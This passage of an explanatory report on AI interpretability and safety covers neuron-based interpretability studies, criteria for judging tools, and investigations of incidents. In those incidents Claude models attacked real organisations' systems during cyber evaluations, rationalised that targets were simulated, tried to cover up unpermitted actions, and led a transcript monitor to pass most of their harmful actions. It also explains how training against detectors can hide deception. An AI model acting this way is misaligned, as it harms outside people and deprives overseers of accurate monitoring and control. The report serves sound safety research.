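*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This does not necessarily contradict the 90% figure, because a person could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how billions of interactions between them produce an answer.

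Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then tested whether the descriptions could predict the neurons' behaviour:

- A judge model that had read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternative was random text.
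- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. Then they put back the activations that a judge had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, in the range where the neuron is strongly active.
- Agents wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is rather easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, passages about Utah would test its description better than random text does. The second test is more impressive. It checks whether the description contains the information from the neuron that the rest of the model depends on, though only where the activation is strong. It resembles a test that *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes for judging features.

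Tigges and colleagues also kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations on each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This suggests that an investigator could ignore most neurons on any one token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model compared with 37.9% in the smallest. But they needed many more neurons in total, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 as in the smallest. For someone who has to explain a single answer, the number matters more than the share, so by this measure the work gets harder as models grow.

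Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found further support for studying neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they judged each neuron by what it adds to the model's computation as well as by what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

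*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind got much the same result with SAEs. However, neurons need no labels or extra training, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped to show that most of the unlearning methods the researchers tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. A knowledge test could not have revealed this, because the score falls whether the knowledge is hidden or removed.

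### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had also changed direction. Its main aim had been to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, though it still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

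Developers may be losing their easiest way of checking on models, which is to read their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking internally, developers will need tools that read activations.

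The other reason is demand for interpretability. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Developers want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to such behaviour, and they need to explain the causes to the public. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment before problems appear.

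Anthropic has moved closer to DeepMind's position, but for partly different reasons. DeepMind's team was disappointed with ambitious methods and found that simple ones, such as reading a model's reasoning, worked surprisingly well. Lindsey expects reading a model's reasoning to become less reliable. Trying simple methods first may still be good advice, but the shutdown case was easy because Gemini's goal appeared in its written reasoning.

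### Five criteria compared

Researchers use several measures of progress, and a method can do well on any of them without explaining the model correctly.

| Criterion | What it measures | How a method can meet it without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How accurately a tool can rebuild an activation from its features or text | False text can carry the information. An NLA that started from false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one. |
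| Faithfulness of a circuit | How much of a behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit | Errors on different prompts can cancel out, very different circuits can all score perfectly, and keeping the whole network always gives a score of 1. |
| Prediction on unseen inputs | Whether an explanation predicts what the model, or one part of it, does on new inputs | The new inputs may be too easy, or a good guesser may manage without the explanation. |
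| Gain over a baseline | How much better people or programs do a task with the tool than with a simpler method | The tool may work for unknown reasons, or the baseline may be weak. |
| Discoveries confirmed by independent evidence | Whether the tool led to a fact that somebody then established in another way | A wrong explanation can point to the right place by luck, and researchers may report only the successes. |

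Randomisation tests can expose some of these failures, because a method that scores just as well on an untrained network is not measuring what the model learned.

Reconstruction is the least informative of the five measures for explaining unexpected behaviour, because it tests how much a tool preserves, and the cause of a strange answer may lie in the small part the tool loses. Confirmed discoveries are the closest to what a developer wants, but they are hard to count, and nobody knows how many false leads researchers followed for each one. The toxic persona feature is convincing because it passed two different tests, steering and early warning, but OpenAI's researchers did not measure how much it improved on a simpler method.

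### Robust or lucky: the AIMO challenge

A shared competition could make such comparisons easier, because every team would face the same task and baselines. MIB already does this for methods that locate circuits, but on controlled tasks such as simple arithmetic. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition with strong models and hard problems. It grew out of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which teams build models to solve olympiad-level mathematics.

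Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. One problem gives a triangle's three side lengths and asks for the length of a segment. The organisers have written the solution as a short program, so they can change the side lengths and compute the new answer automatically. If a model solves the original but fails on most variants, its success on that problem counts as brittle. The organisers leave out unclear cases.

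The planned competition has 180 problems, 150 for training and 30 for a private test, and at least eight models, which gives roughly 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. One track covers the best models of any size. Another covers only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so that methods such as SAEs and transcoders are practical for teams to use. Entries are scored on accuracy, the share of cases they classify correctly.

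The organisers tried two baselines on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the activation at the last token of the problem reached 58%, and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points respectively, so the probe may be no better than guessing.

The final ranking may also be uncertain. If the 240 cases were independent, an entry that scored 70% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 76%. The interval is probably wider, because the cases come from only 30 problems and a difficult problem may affect all eight models. The organisers plan to compare entries case by case, which will detect smaller differences than comparing overall scores.

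The design avoids a weakness of many interpretability studies, because an independent experiment supplies the right answer and entrants cannot choose their own examples. But it rewards prediction, and the better of the two baselines beats the other by using the model's confidence, without identifying any mechanism. The organisers also accept behavioural evidence, so a team might do well by writing its own variants of each problem and running the model on them.

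## How partial explanations entered safety decisions

A company that investigates an incident or decides whether to release a model usually can't work out the right answers beforehand, the way the organisers of a competition can. Anthropic had to do both in 2026, and each time it used evidence from its models' internals but gave that evidence little weight by itself.

### The incidents and the first explanation

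On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. This happened during tests in which a model must find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

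On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident. AISI had deliberately given models internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 had used that access against real people and organisations outside the test. This happened in 9 of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI and Anthropic had both switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. AISI found no real-world harm, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

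Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and admitted that it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed. AISI had been more cautious, and in August was not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

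### What the transcripts showed

Anthropic was most concerned about a run in which Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside companies then installed. To find out whether the model could have recognised that it was on the real internet, Anthropic showed each result of the model's actions separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

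The comparison is slightly uneven, because the copies were asked directly and the original model was not. But when the original did take a view, it nearly always judged the system to be simulated. It could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but something about its situation stopped it from doing so.

The investigators then ran counterfactual experiments, in which they edited a transcript, restarted the model from that point and checked whether it behaved differently. They did this for Mythos 5, for Claude Opus 4.7, and for an unreleased research model:

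| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was real | The original plan fell to 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Actions against the target went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Actions against the target fell from 69% to 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
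| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | Backing down rose from 5.5% to 100% |

The first result is the strongest evidence against an honest mistake. With the added signs, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead just as often. If it had gone ahead because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made some difference.

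However, a model can treat a target as possibly real but still probably simulated. The explicit statement removed that doubt, and Mythos 5 then dropped its plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its stated belief therefore seems to have mattered somewhat, but much less than Anthropic had assumed in July.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified its target as a real company, but treated the company as having agreed to take part. A notice about permission therefore changed its behaviour, but evidence that the company was real did not. The research model looks better in its transcript because it stopped when it recognised a real company's name. But when the investigators restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

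The models also tended to continue whatever they had started. Without a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the investigators gave it one, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

### What the internals added

Anthropic used two interpretability tools, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and the *template lens* (T-lens), to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The T-lens measures how closely the model's current activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text.

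The T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when the model described its environment as simulated, at 11.6% of token positions in those sentences compared with 8.2% in matched ones. The NLA produced a more direct hint. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model referred to a simulation, the NLA's text called something real although nothing the model wrote nearby did.

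The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an NLA calls simulated things real. The word "real" is also ambiguous. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, and the NLA's text described a real one as having loaded. That could mean the model had identified the page as genuine, or only that the page was working.

Anthropic also ran the NLA on the model's answers to follow-up questions, looking for signs that the model was making excuses. An answer counted only if at least ten of its tokens showed such signs in at least three of five NLA readings. This was true of 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. One NLA description read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may simply describe the text, since the model was arguing that its situation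 was simulated.

The same test on the research model included a comparison. The investigators asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers, it said it would not but then continued anyway, and 10 of these answers showed signs of excuse-making. None of the answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped showed such signs. This is what one would expect if the NLA had detected real excuse-making, but the evidence may be weak. Only 15 other answers to that question said the model would not continue. If those 15 were the comparison group, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signs among them even if the signs were equally common in both groups.

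Anthropic concludes that the internals "weakly" suggest a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it represented. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the investigation's main finding is that the reasoning was biased. The transcript edits are arguably better evidence than either, because they measure the model's behaviour without relying on its account of itself.

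### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Investigating the reasoning also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. One of its monitors is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When the investigators removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

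However, hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not be a good fix. The same monitor would probably have caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote about it. Anthropic is making the monitor more robust and has added another monitor in the meantime.

Other changes include monitors that can block an action before it happens, better-isolated test environments, and new requirements for outside partners. Anthropic also added tests to its pre-release checks, including an exercise with no permitted solution. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. By October it could resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

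Nearly all of these changes would have made sense whatever Mythos 5 had believed. A test environment should not have an accidental internet connection, whether or not the model is honest. The model's motives matter more for deciding how to change its training, but the investigation was less successful at explaining them. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, but the rate did not rise during training, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

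### AISI's account

AISI investigated its own incident and published its findings on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published its assessment of the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues relied mainly on written reasoning, questions and edited transcripts. Any weakness in Anthropic's interpretability tools therefore does not affect their evidence, but the evidence depends heavily on what the models wrote.

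During a long task, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary. In one such task, Mythos 5 was about to attack a software developer. The researchers edited its summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would cause harm. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

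The researchers then listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and counted them in each model's answers. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. All of them supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the developer's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

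Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The errors all pointed in one direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer was real and a model that reaches the wrong answer will usually have bad arguments for it. The researchers think the motive was probably to finish the task, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

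### Better training or suspicion of a test?

In AISI's simulations of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5, all newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI says the newer models may have behaved well because they suspected their alignment was being tested.

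AISI's objection is based on how often the models wrote that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

Anthropic's evidence comes from separate simulations scored for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. These results support the training explanation better than a comparison of finished models, but they do not rule out the alternative, because training can also make a model better at recognising tests, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

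The tendency to reason badly cannot be the whole explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. Mythos 5's average score was about 4, slightly better than that of older models such as Opus 4.6. Yet in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, much less often than Mythos 5 but more often than Opus 4.6.

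What a model suspects also matters. It is more likely to attack targets it thinks are simulated, because nobody seems to get hurt, but more likely to hold back if it thinks someone is testing its alignment. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake.

Researchers could test AISI's explanation by steering a newer model to suppress its internal representation of being in an alignment test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. However, the steering might again change more than that representation.

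### Evidence from internals at release

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and safety test results. The evidence in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features had influenced the model's behaviour.

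The system card for Mythos 5 followed in June. In it, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Anthropic still rated the model's overall behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's. The finding about awareness described a known fault in more detail, and Anthropic released the model.

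In hindsight, the card described the right kind of problem but not its severity. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as serious as the incidents revealed. It had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Reading the model's activations could not make up for this, because researchers can do so only in situations they have thought to create.

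Risk reports try to go further than system cards by arguing how likely a model is to cause serious harm. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected any coherent misalignment. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that some passages covered only risks from failures similar to those it had already found in the model.

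The alignment review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of Mythos Preview was also short, at 24 hours. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology argues in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that safety decisions should therefore depend less on tests before deployment and more on monitoring after it.

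In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the new report moderately reassuring, provided Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

### Why finding nothing proves less than finding something

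The April argument depends on how often an assessment would miss a misaligned model. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 5% of models like the one under review are secretly misaligned. A tool flags 50% of the misaligned models, and also 4% of the innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model is misaligned is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.50}{0.05 \times 0.50 + 0.95 \times 0.04} \approx 40\%$$

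and the probability that an unflagged model is misaligned is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.50}{0.05 \times 0.50 + 0.95 \times 0.96} \approx 2.7\%$$

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are misaligned. The tool flags 25 of these and 38 of the other 950, so 25 of its 63 flags are correct. It doesn't flag the remaining 937 models, which include 25 misaligned ones.

A flag raises the probability of misalignment eightfold, while the absence of one lowers it by slightly less than half. Aligned models rarely trigger the tool, but misaligned ones often fail to trigger it too. Even so, a flagged model is more likely to be aligned than misaligned, so a flag justifies further investigation but doesn't establish misalignment.

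The tool would have to catch about 91% of misaligned models for finding nothing to reduce the probability of misalignment from 5% to 0.5%. If a second tool with the same error rates as the first also found nothing, the probability would fall from 2.7% to 1.4%, but only if the tools' errors were independent. The second tool would add nothing if both missed the same models, which could easily happen with an NLA and an SAE that read the same layer.

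The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of attempts. If the 4% applied to each transcript instead of each model, an investigator who ran the tool on 50 transcripts from an innocent model would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. A few striking examples from a long transcript are therefore weak evidence unless the investigator reports how often the tool produces them when nothing is wrong.

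Nobody knows the catch rate for hidden misalignment in a new model. Auditing games provide estimates, but only for behaviour that researchers have planted. Much of the reassurance in a risk report may therefore come from the starting probability. Redwood Research's post suggests something similar. It says current assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the first place.

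### What outside reviewers could see

Companies write their own system cards and risk reports, so readers have to trust that they looked hard enough and reported what they found. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked some of these reports. In March 2026, it used an unredacted copy to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May, it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI models automating research. Both times, METR published a review and then an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

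A reviewer with an unredacted report can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but needs further access to check the evidence itself. In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Reviewers can test many claims about what a model does by reading that reasoning, but to test a claim about its activations they also need the weights, or someone at the company who will run the experiment.

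The incidents led to broader access for outside investigators. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident. Anthropic missed the fourth case in its first search and found it while collecting transcripts for METR.

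In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

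All of this access depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic reportedly did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), though AISI did include the model in its October experiments.

### Training against the tool

A tool that detects bad behaviour can also be used in training, by penalising the model whenever the tool raises a flag. This can teach the model to stop misbehaving or to misbehave in ways the tool does not detect, because training rewards both equally.

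Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in every 1,000, and a tool catches 50 of them. After a round of training with penalties, the model gives only 5 deceptive answers of the kind the tool catches, but 45 of the kind it misses. Flags have fallen by 90% but deception by only half, so a developer who goes by the flags will think the model has improved far more than it has. The tool now catches only 10% of the deceptive answers, down from 50%.

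The tool also becomes less useful for deciding whether to release the model. If its catch rate for misaligned models fell from 50% to 10% in the earlier example, finding nothing would lower the probability of misalignment only from 5% to 4.7%.

Developers can create this problem by accident. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the code that assigned rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that earned rewards, even if that reasoning didn't reflect how it reached its answers. Anthropic discusses such risks in its April update under the heading "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

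The same could happen to tools that read activations. Training changes the weights that produce the activations, so a penalty based on a probe or an NLA could move the evidence of deception to where the tool does not detect it. Developers run less risk if they use a tool to find the cause of a problem and then fix the cause, as Anthropic could do once it had found the faulty translation data behind Claude's replies in the wrong language. Even this carries some risk, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the tool finds nothing is also selecting for models that the tool cannot catch. Developers would have a fairer test at the end if they kept at least one tool out of all training decisions.
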